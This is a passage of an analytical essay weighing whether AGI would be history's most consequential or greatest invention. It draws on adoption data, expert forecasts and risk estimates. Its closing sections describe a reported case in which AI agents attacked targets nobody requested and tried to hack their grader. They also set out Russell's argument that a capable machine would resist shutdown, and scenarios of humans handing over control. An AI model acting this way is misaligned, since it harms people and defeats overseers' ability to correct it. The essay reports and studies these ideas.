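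They argue more convincingly that a shortage of findings does not hold science back. If so, a machine that produced findings easily would be less valuable than Good or Altman supposes. The slow pace of drug testing fits this view.

Even if AGI is not a milestone, it could still be the most consequential invention in history. Steam and printing weren't milestones in this sense, since both took decades to have much effect. Of the seven inventions compared earlier, only the bomb had both of the properties that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, and few people would rank it above farming for that reason. Their argument does weaken the idea that AGI alone would deserve the credit. They write that the long-term implications "are not a property of AGI itself", because those depend on what people build around it, as was also true of steam.

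### Spreading it or being first

*Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces much of Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in diffusion to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding argues that a country gains much more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first. For example, Germany dominated the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead of its rivals. Ding attributes this largely to the many ordinary mechanical engineers the United States trained, who could put new machines to use.

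*AGI is not a milestone* applies this to the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2025 it estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. On this view, the more important American lead is in cloud computing, digital records and trained workers, which no government can create quickly.

Ding also distrusts forecasts of AGI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes Ding as saying that people around him have been predicting AGI within two years since 2017: "It’s always two years away from being two years away." He takes this as a reason to lean towards the diffusion view, though he adds that forecasting technology is very difficult. Repeated false alarms are a good reason to trust those forecasters less. But AI has improved a great deal since 2017, and AGI could be just as important if it arrives late.

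His theory may also fit AGI less well than it fits electricity. America needed all those engineers because machines couldn't install themselves. An AGI could do much of the work that diffusion requires, such as rewriting a company's old software or training its staff. But it couldn't grant itself a licence to practise medicine, and the slowest steps are often those that need outside approval.

### The case that AI is abnormal

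In the same month that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's reply to the essay argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users of AI, although the boldest users will set the pace.

The group's main example is doctors. A hospital may spend months choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT right away without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks AI spread this quickly because it is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

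Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a very different figure for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Since both figures cover the same profession at about the same time, the difference probably comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use. Either side can easily find a statistic that supports its view.

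The group also says that its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The two sides differ mainly over whose adoption of AI matters. Average productivity depends on hospitals that adopt AI slowly as well as those that adopt it quickly, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to focus on adoption across the economy if the question is how soon most people become richer. But an intelligence explosion would need only a few companies to adopt AI quickly, and no regulator stops them from using their own models.

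Those companies do adopt it quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers went from writing code themselves, to using chatbots that supplied snippets, to using agents that write and edit whole files. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Electric motors took decades to spread through factories to that extent. But writing code is only part of research. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concerns two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

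The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Like LeCun, it points out how quickly teenagers learn to drive. It concludes that self-driving cars must have taken two decades because today's AI learns inefficiently from data, a limitation that need not be permanent.

That is a fair reply about learning, but a company also has to show that its car is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A new kind of driver would need to go about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Better learning doesn't shorten that test. But teenagers don't have to pass it before they drive, so this limit on how fast self-driving cars spread is partly a choice that societies could make differently.

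### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. The first two are that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade. The statement defines strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learn and adapt at least as well as the best humans.

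All five authors also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. The three who co-wrote *AI 2027* expect AI "more important than any other technology ever developed" to follow rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't endorse that ranking, but they accept in the statement that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful.

The two sides are much closer on Losey's claim than their reputations suggest, because it is conditional. They mostly disagree about whether the condition will soon be met. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe a company can create strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger. They think it would have to learn through long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast it could arrive. They treat the eventual result as too distant to foresee or plan for. The other authors expect strong AGI sooner,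 and their own median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035.

Some of the shared forecasts can already be checked. The forecasters thought it possible that AI would match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra came close in September 2026, at least in the more favourable set-up. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That looks doubtful after the Riemann proof, even though Claude had Alpöge's guidance. Their forecast about an everyday task may hold up better. None of them would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

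### What adoption figures can show

Both sides expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, so gradual spread is only weak evidence for one side over the other. Suppose adoption as slow as today's had a 90% chance under one view and an 80% chance under the other. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then be only 53% confident in the first. Slow adoption of current systems is even weaker evidence about how important AGI would be, since AGI by definition could do things that current systems can't.

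Fast gains in ability are also weak evidence about effects on society. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, interest in the normal-technology view surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their argument never depended on AI progress stalling. They add that a breakthrough shouldn't count against it either.

That goes a little too far. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would break their framework, so any breakthrough that makes strong AGI more likely also makes it more likely that they are wrong. They concede something close to this in a footnote, which says that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively.

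### Firms, code and jobs in 2026

The United States Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026, reports that the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. But a firm can answer yes if one clerk has tried a chatbot or if it has reorganised itself around AI, so the figure measures the third of Narayanan's steps much better than the fourth.

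Workers seem to be ahead of their employers. A Gallup poll reported by Transformer found that AI use among employees who can do most of their work digitally had risen from 28% in mid-2023 to 66%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because office workers are concentrated in large firms and Gallup left out jobs that can't be done at a screen. Still, the gap between them roughly fits the AI Futures Project's description of individuals adopting AI before their institutions decide anything. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, took the opposite view of such behaviour in November. His *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes people as adopting AI in the most normal way imaginable, and calls it boring.

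McKinsey, a consulting firm that also sells advice on AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this pattern if organisations take years to adapt, as factories did with electricity. But AI could still be creating value that doesn't show up in profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition forces prices down by the same amount, customers gain but profits don't rise.

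In programming, the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported in September 2026 on a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

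This is good evidence for the gap between methods and products, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. It is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's 80% figure, since a company can produce far more code without a matching increase in software that people want. But some of the extra code may have improved existing programs, which release and download counts would not fully capture.

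The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs concerns young people. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first studied the payroll records of millions of American workers, comparing jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming and customer service, with jobs that it can't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a summary of their revised study, which uses more data, in August 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than that of their peers, compared with 13% in the first version. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers.

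The 2025 study compared workers within the same firm, which rules out the explanation that exposed jobs happened to be in struggling companies. It doesn't rule out other causes that affect programmers more than nurses. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. Nor does a 19% gap between groups mean that AI destroyed 19% of those jobs, since some of the young people may have found work in faster-growing occupations. If AI is the main cause, however, it has begun to change who gets hired within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with steam or electricity.

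### Revenue and productivity

Revenue is the least ordinary of the figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

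If both reports are right, the two companies together were taking in about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of world output. That is tiny compared with the effects people predict for AGI. But if their revenue tripled every year, it would reach about 10% of world output in four years, and nobody can tell from early growth when it will slow. Growth can slow quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

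Revenue shows that customers want the product enough to pay for it, which a count of users doesn't. It is weak evidence that they profit from it, because firms also buy things for fear of missing out. High sales don't guarantee the sellers a profit either. According to Transformer, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 didn't earn back its research and development costs in the four months before its replacement arrived.

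AI's effects should eventually appear in output per worker, but the early ones were small. A study cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, twice the share that had used personal computers three years after their launch. But most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875%. Productivity ordinarily grows about 2% a year, so even the top of that range equals roughly five months' growth.

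Usage has grown since then, but AI's effect is hard to detect in national statistics because productivity growth varies for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose it typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points in a given year. If AI added 0.38 points to annual growth, as much as steam did at its peak, economists would need about 60 years of data to be reasonably sure that growth had risen. Growth of 30% a year would be obvious within months. Economists can therefore use productivity figures to tell that explosive growth hasn't begun, but they could easily miss an effect as large as steam's.

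## What do experts and the public expect?

Adoption figures can't yet show where AI will rank among inventions, so for now any ranking is a matter of judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked a large panel how AI's impact on society by the end of 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. This is similar to Losey's question, but not the same.

### The panel

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe recruiting it from their lists of about 4,000 people whom a policymaker might consult about AI. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The paper's authors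 include Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, so the project doesn't represent only one side of the debate.

The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public group's answers to match the population by age, income, party and other traits, but its members have probably thought more about the questions than respondents to an ordinary poll.

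Self-selection can skew such a panel's results. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI's dangers seriously, made up 28% of the experts who answered the first survey but 14% of those on the original lists. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the lists. Correcting for both imbalances hardly changed the results.

The institute asked about AI's rank in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best evidence of how opinion has moved comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

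### Where they put AI

Each panelist divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10 of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the wheel is a 9. The institute's example of a 10 is the rise of humans.

| Group | Below level 8 | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, summer 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
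| Public, summer 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

In 2026 the experts gave the top two levels 35% in total, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%.

Level 10 would clearly make AI the most consequential invention so far, since no earlier invention has reached it. Level 9 is harder to interpret because the institute put the whole Industrial Revolution there, alongside individual inventions such as the wheel. AI at that level might outrank every individual invention or fall short of several, depending on where in the level it landed. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a chance of between 11% and 35% that AI will be the most consequential invention by 2040.

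Some leaders of AI companies are much more confident. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Each level of the scale is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below, so a change that size would be level 10, which the experts think unlikely.

An 11% chance of level 10 can still matter a great deal. If a level-8 technology has an impact of 1, level 9 counts as 10 and level 10 as 100. The experts' average forecast then gives AI an expected impact of 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or about 14, and level 10 accounts for 11 of that. This is more than the impact of a typical level-9 technology, although the experts' average level is only about 8. Silver's scale has no unit, so the 14 doesn't measure anything real. But someone deciding how seriously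 to take AI should probably give more weight to the 11% than to the average.

### How opinion moved

Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

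Much of the change was towards level 8. The share of repeat experts who considered it the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters had most often chosen level 7, the level of credit cards and social media, but by 2026 they too most often chose level 8. This is good evidence that well-informed people increasingly see AI as comparable to electricity, but much weaker evidence that they think it will outrank every other invention. The respondents answered before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, which may have changed some minds.

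The panel shows little divide between economists, who have a reputation for doubting AI, and people who work in the industry, who have a reputation for believing in it. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert on every question where one answer clearly implied more progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. With groups this small, though, the comparisons could easily have missed moderate differences.

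In their written reasons, panelists who ranked AI highly argued that it would add to human intelligence and surpass it, and that AI would improve AI. One thought it might give ordinary people intelligence as the printing press had given them information. Those who ranked it lower expected bottlenecks. One compared these to the Suez and Panama canals, where a blockage costs more as the world ships more goods. Another saw current AI as an extension of the internet, and one asked how AI would deliver things people want, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

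The institute pays panelists partly for accuracy on other questions, but it won't score this one because it considers the answer "inherently subjective". Instead, it offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations.

### AI by 2040 is not AGI

The question was about whatever AI exists in 2040, and most of the experts don't expect that to include AGI. Their median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the same condition, the median expert gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 25% by the 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 gives about a 20% chance that it will exist by the end of 2039.

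The experts were therefore mostly ranking AI that falls short of AGI. Even an AGI that arrived in 2038 would have only two years to produce its effects before the forecast ends, whereas steam took 80 years or more. So a panelist could give level 10 a 2% chance by 2040 and still be certain that Losey is right.

The figures are even consistent with a lot of confidence in AGI. Suppose AI can reach level 10 by 2040 only if AGI exists by then. An 11% chance of level 10 and a 20% chance of AGI would then imply slightly better than even odds of reaching level 10 by 2040 if AGI arrives by that date. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with medians, and the people who expect AGI soon may not be typical of the panel. The odds would be lower if AI could reach level 10 without AGI.

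The panel also gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%, more than the 20% chance of AGI. Some of that probability must come from futures in which AI rivals farming or the Industrial Revolution without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. If the panelists are right, AGI may matter less as a dividing line than Losey's sentence suggests.

### Were they too cautious?

The panelists may be underestimating AI. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would get by 2025.

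In the 2026 survey, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in human expert time, that an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours, so most of the gain expected for 2026 had already occurred.

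The same has happened in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and 60% by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems. For the proof to count under the forecast's rules, there must still be a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If people did part of the work, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the problem probably could not have been solved without it. The proof may well meet these conditions. A single event that was given a 10% chance doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, but this one fits the pattern.

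These misses are about what AI can do, but most of the panelists who ranked AI low argued that energy, regulation and the physical world would slow its effects however clever it became. A proof that comes sooner than expected doesn't refute that argument, but it does make early AGI more likely, which should move some probability towards the higher levels.

### A flaw in another question

The best-known criticism of the panel is about a different question, in which the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and had panelists predict what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match. The institute then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a predicted share of votes isn't a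 probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

That mistake doesn't affect the ranking of AI, because the institute asked directly for the probability of each level in that question. The post's other main complaint was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, so no scenario suited a panelist who expected stagnation. The ranking question handles this better, since its lowest level is a leading brand of windscreen wiper. One of the report's authors also replied that this question covers the full range of possibilities better.

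But the post also gives reasons to worry about how survey questions are worded. In another of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as being struck by lightning. The panelists also used percentages when they ranked AI. Someone with no opinion might spread 100% evenly over the six levels, which would put almost 17% on level 10. The experts' 11% is therefore best read loosely, as unlikely but well worth considering.

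### The public

The American public ranks AI lower than the experts do. In 2025 the public group most often expected AI to be a technology of the decade, like social media. On average, the group gave AI a 43% chance of reaching level 8 or above, while the experts gave it 63%.

The public also expected slower progress in AI itself, predicting less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. The scenario question was one of the few exceptions. The public predicted that 26% of the panel would choose rapid progress, slightly more than the experts' 23%. The public may therefore rank AI lower mainly because it expects AI to be less capable. Or people may be judging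 AI by the chatbots they have used while taking electricity for granted.

Public opinion is weak evidence about how AI will eventually rank among inventions, because few people have any reason to know how much electricity or steam power changed the world. It does show that the claim is not yet widely accepted.

### If machines could do everything

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers a question much closer to Losey's, because it assumes that the machine exists. The group calls this high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That standard is more demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI because it includes physical work. AI Impacts asked how likely such machines would be to dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten.

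In both 2016 and 2022, the median answer was 20% within two years of the machine's arrival and 80% within thirty. If the researchers are right, this strongly supports the conditional claim. If science has made discoveries at a steady rate for 400 years, as assumed earlier, a tenfold speed-up would add as many discoveries as all of science so far in about 44 years.

But AI researchers are experts on building AI, not on how quickly the rest of the world could use it. Only about one in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied. Those who did were also less sure of the mechanism than the 80% suggests. When asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years, they were spread fairly evenly from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely".

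Wording matters here too. AI Impacts got median dates for full automation that were 69 years apart, depending largely on whether it asked about "tasks" or "occupations". Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in a later round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such an outcome would belong at level 10, whatever else AI achieved.

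## Can it be the greatest invention if it may end badly?

An AGI that killed everyone would be the most consequential invention in history, but few people would call it the greatest. In ordinary speech, a great invention is one that people are glad to have. Losey clearly uses the word that way, since all four of his reasons are benefits. He therefore needs AGI's effects to be good on balance as well as larger than those of any earlier invention. But estimates of economic growth and levels on the Technological Richter Scale mostly concern the size of the effects.

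Older inventions show that an invention can be consequential without being good. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains around the world for decades, but few people would call it a great invention. Haber's method of making ammonia is a mixed case. It helped to feed billions of people, but it also supplied the German army with explosives in the First World War. People who call it great are judging that the good it did outweighs the harm.

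### One premise, two forecasts

Hopeful and fearful forecasters both assume that machines will become more capable than people. A machine that could out-think every biologist might find a cure or design a disease that no person could. For this reason, Good added a condition to his claim that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, which was that they could keep it under control.

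Alexandr Wang drew both conclusions in the essay he posted on 22 November. Business Today reports that he considered the Riemann Hypothesis harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field. He reasoned that if AI could help prove it, AI now has the intelligence to outperform people elsewhere and lacks only know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. He also argued that AI research is easier than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models could automate it and improve themselves.

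Wang inferred from this that AI would probably contribute more to progress than the best humans in nearly every field. He also found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

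The weakest step in Wang's argument is the one from proofs, which a computer can check, to every other field. This weakness counts against both his hopes for what AI will discover and his fear that we will lose control of it. If he exaggerates the discoveries, there is less reason to fear losing control, but anyone who shares his hopes can't easily dismiss the danger by calling AI a mere tool. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein is consistent on this point, since according to Common Dreams she denies that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies in the "technofascists" who control the software.

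The two forecasts are partly independent, though. Jones warns that weak links may hold back the benefits, so AI could become very dangerous before it becomes very useful.

### How people could lose control

Stuart Russell, who signed the 2014 warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. He says engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, which a capable machine will pursue literally. People rarely put everything they care about into an objective, so the machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. King Midas had this problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The machine would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective when it is off. Russell wants engineers to build machines that are uncertain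 about what people want and therefore accept correction.

One reply is that language models have already learned a great deal from their training text about what people want, so nobody has to write it all down. That helps, but a model can know what people want and still do something else if its training rewarded a high score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that judged their performance. The defence that these agents were still pursuing a task people had set is not very reassuring, because Russell expects trouble to start in just that way.

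Nobody was hurt and the attack did little economic damage, so it is evidence of the tendency and not of a catastrophe. Amodei worries, without giving a probability, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's November essay raises a further problem. People might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals people intended, if it were far beyond their understanding. Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand because other programs can check it. No program can do the same for a plan to reform the tax system, so people would have to take the plan on trust or do without it.

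thezvi expects people to give up control even if their machines obey them. A company that let a fast, cheap AI make its decisions would beat one that waited for its managers, and the same would be true of countries. Everyone would then be under pressure to hand over more and more. This could happen without any machine rebelling, and it is close to the handover that Wang warns about.

### Can people make the risk small?

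Amodei has higher hopes for AI than most of its enthusiasts. He believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In September he nevertheless called on the industry to slow down, because AI's growing ability to build better AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm it.

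Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained why he thinks the benefits are still worth pursuing. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

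He is surely right that the chance isn't fixed, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to make it small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely, or why the company would notice in time if it couldn't. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build such AI safely, but that promise depends on the company's ability to find out.

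The right choices also depend on people who may not want to make them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal in September, while President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The American government has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but this falls far short of an agreed limit on the speed of AI development.

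Altman's recent statements seem inconsistent. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports that in October he wanted the world to accept some misuse, scams and hacks in exchange for much larger benefits. At the end of November he called for limits on superintelligence. The next day, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

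These positions fit together if Altman sees scams as a harm worth accepting and loss of control as something to rule out. Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that he had already described lost control and concentrated power as outcomes "that we must avoid". The world can recover from many scams, but perhaps not from losing control of its future. However, the same models bring both kinds of risk, so nobody can accept one and refuse the other by choosing which model to release.

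### Very good, very bad, or both

Silver thinks a level-10 technology would turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and a chart in his book gives each about even odds. thezvi agrees about the extremes but thinks the odds are "definitely against us". He says that whenever he imagines surviving such a technology, something has to go much better than he expects. He also says that much of his remaining hope comes from the possibility that his reasoning is wrong.

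He is much more optimistic about less powerful AI. If AI stopped at level 7, he would be at least 90% confident of a substantially good result, and at level 8 he would still be at least 70% confident of an extraordinarily good one. On this view, the closer AI comes to being the most consequential invention, the less likely it is to be a good one. Losey, by contrast, expects the benefits to keep growing as AI becomes more capable.

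Others doubt that the outcome will be simply good or bad. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists many "forks in the road", such as what rights digital minds should have, who gets the resources of space, and whether AI improves or worsens public debate. People could handle some of these well and others badly. Forethought doesn't expect many of them to go well by default, since they would come much faster than institutions normally work.

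Ownership may matter as much as control. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how AI could replace workers from the bottom of organisations to the top, until the powerful no longer need most people's labour and have little reason to look after them. This could happen without anyone losing control of a machine. The owners of AI could do extremely well, and average income might still rise, while most people lost their income and influence. The essay calls this a prophecy that people can still prevent.

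### What the panel expects

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the expert panel that ranked AI on Silver's scale what AI's overall impact on the United States would be over the next 20 years. Of the experts, 57.5% expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. But 68.4% of the experts thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

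"Somewhat positive" is a much weaker judgment than "greatest invention in history", and the question covers only one country. The 20 years also end before 2050, the experts' median date for AGI. Pew Research Center (2025) reported almost the same figure for experts on a similar question, 56%, but only 17% for the public. Many of the institute's public panelists had taken part in its earlier studies, which may explain some of the difference.

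The panel also expects harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. These forecasts are consistent with the favourable view of AI's overall impact. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, and most people still think aviation is worthwhile.

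The institute also asked about a much worse and more relevant catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population, that would be more than 800 million deaths. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
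| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% figure is the closest the panel came to estimating the risk if somebody builds AGI. It may be too high for an AGI that arrives in 2050, since panelists said rapid progress is dangerous partly because it leaves less time to adapt.

Surveys also use "catastrophe" for very different things. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in damage. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, a far graver claim than the experts' estimates.

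The same panel expects large benefits from rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Economic growth in rich countries would reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, while growth in poorer ones would stay close to 6%.

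Yet the forecasters expect people's average rating of their own lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. That would be a disappointing result for the greatest invention in history. But this is a demanding standard, and nobody knows whether the wheel or the printing press made people much more satisfied with their lives.

### A worked example

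Suppose AGI adds 100 units of value if it goes well and destroys 1,000 if it ends in catastrophe. Suppose also that the best earlier invention added 50. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, AGI's expected value is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

To measure how consequential it is, ignore whether the effect is good or bad and add the two terms instead of subtracting.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected size of effect | Expected value |
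|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 118 | 78 |
| 5% | 145 | 45 |
| 10% | 190 | −10 |
| 20% | 280 | −120 |

AGI is more consequential than the earlier invention in every row, and a higher risk makes it even more consequential. But judged in advance, it is the greater invention only if *p* is below about 4.5%. If *p* is above about 9%, it would be better not to build it.

Those thresholds depend on how bad the catastrophe is. If it destroyed 100 units, building AGI would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%. If it destroyed 100,000, perhaps because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, the limit would be about 0.1%. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about whether to build AGI.

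The verdict could also change afterwards. If people took a 20% risk and were lucky, their descendants would enjoy the 100 units and might well call AGI the greatest invention ever. They would be right about how it turned out, but building it would still have been a bad bet.
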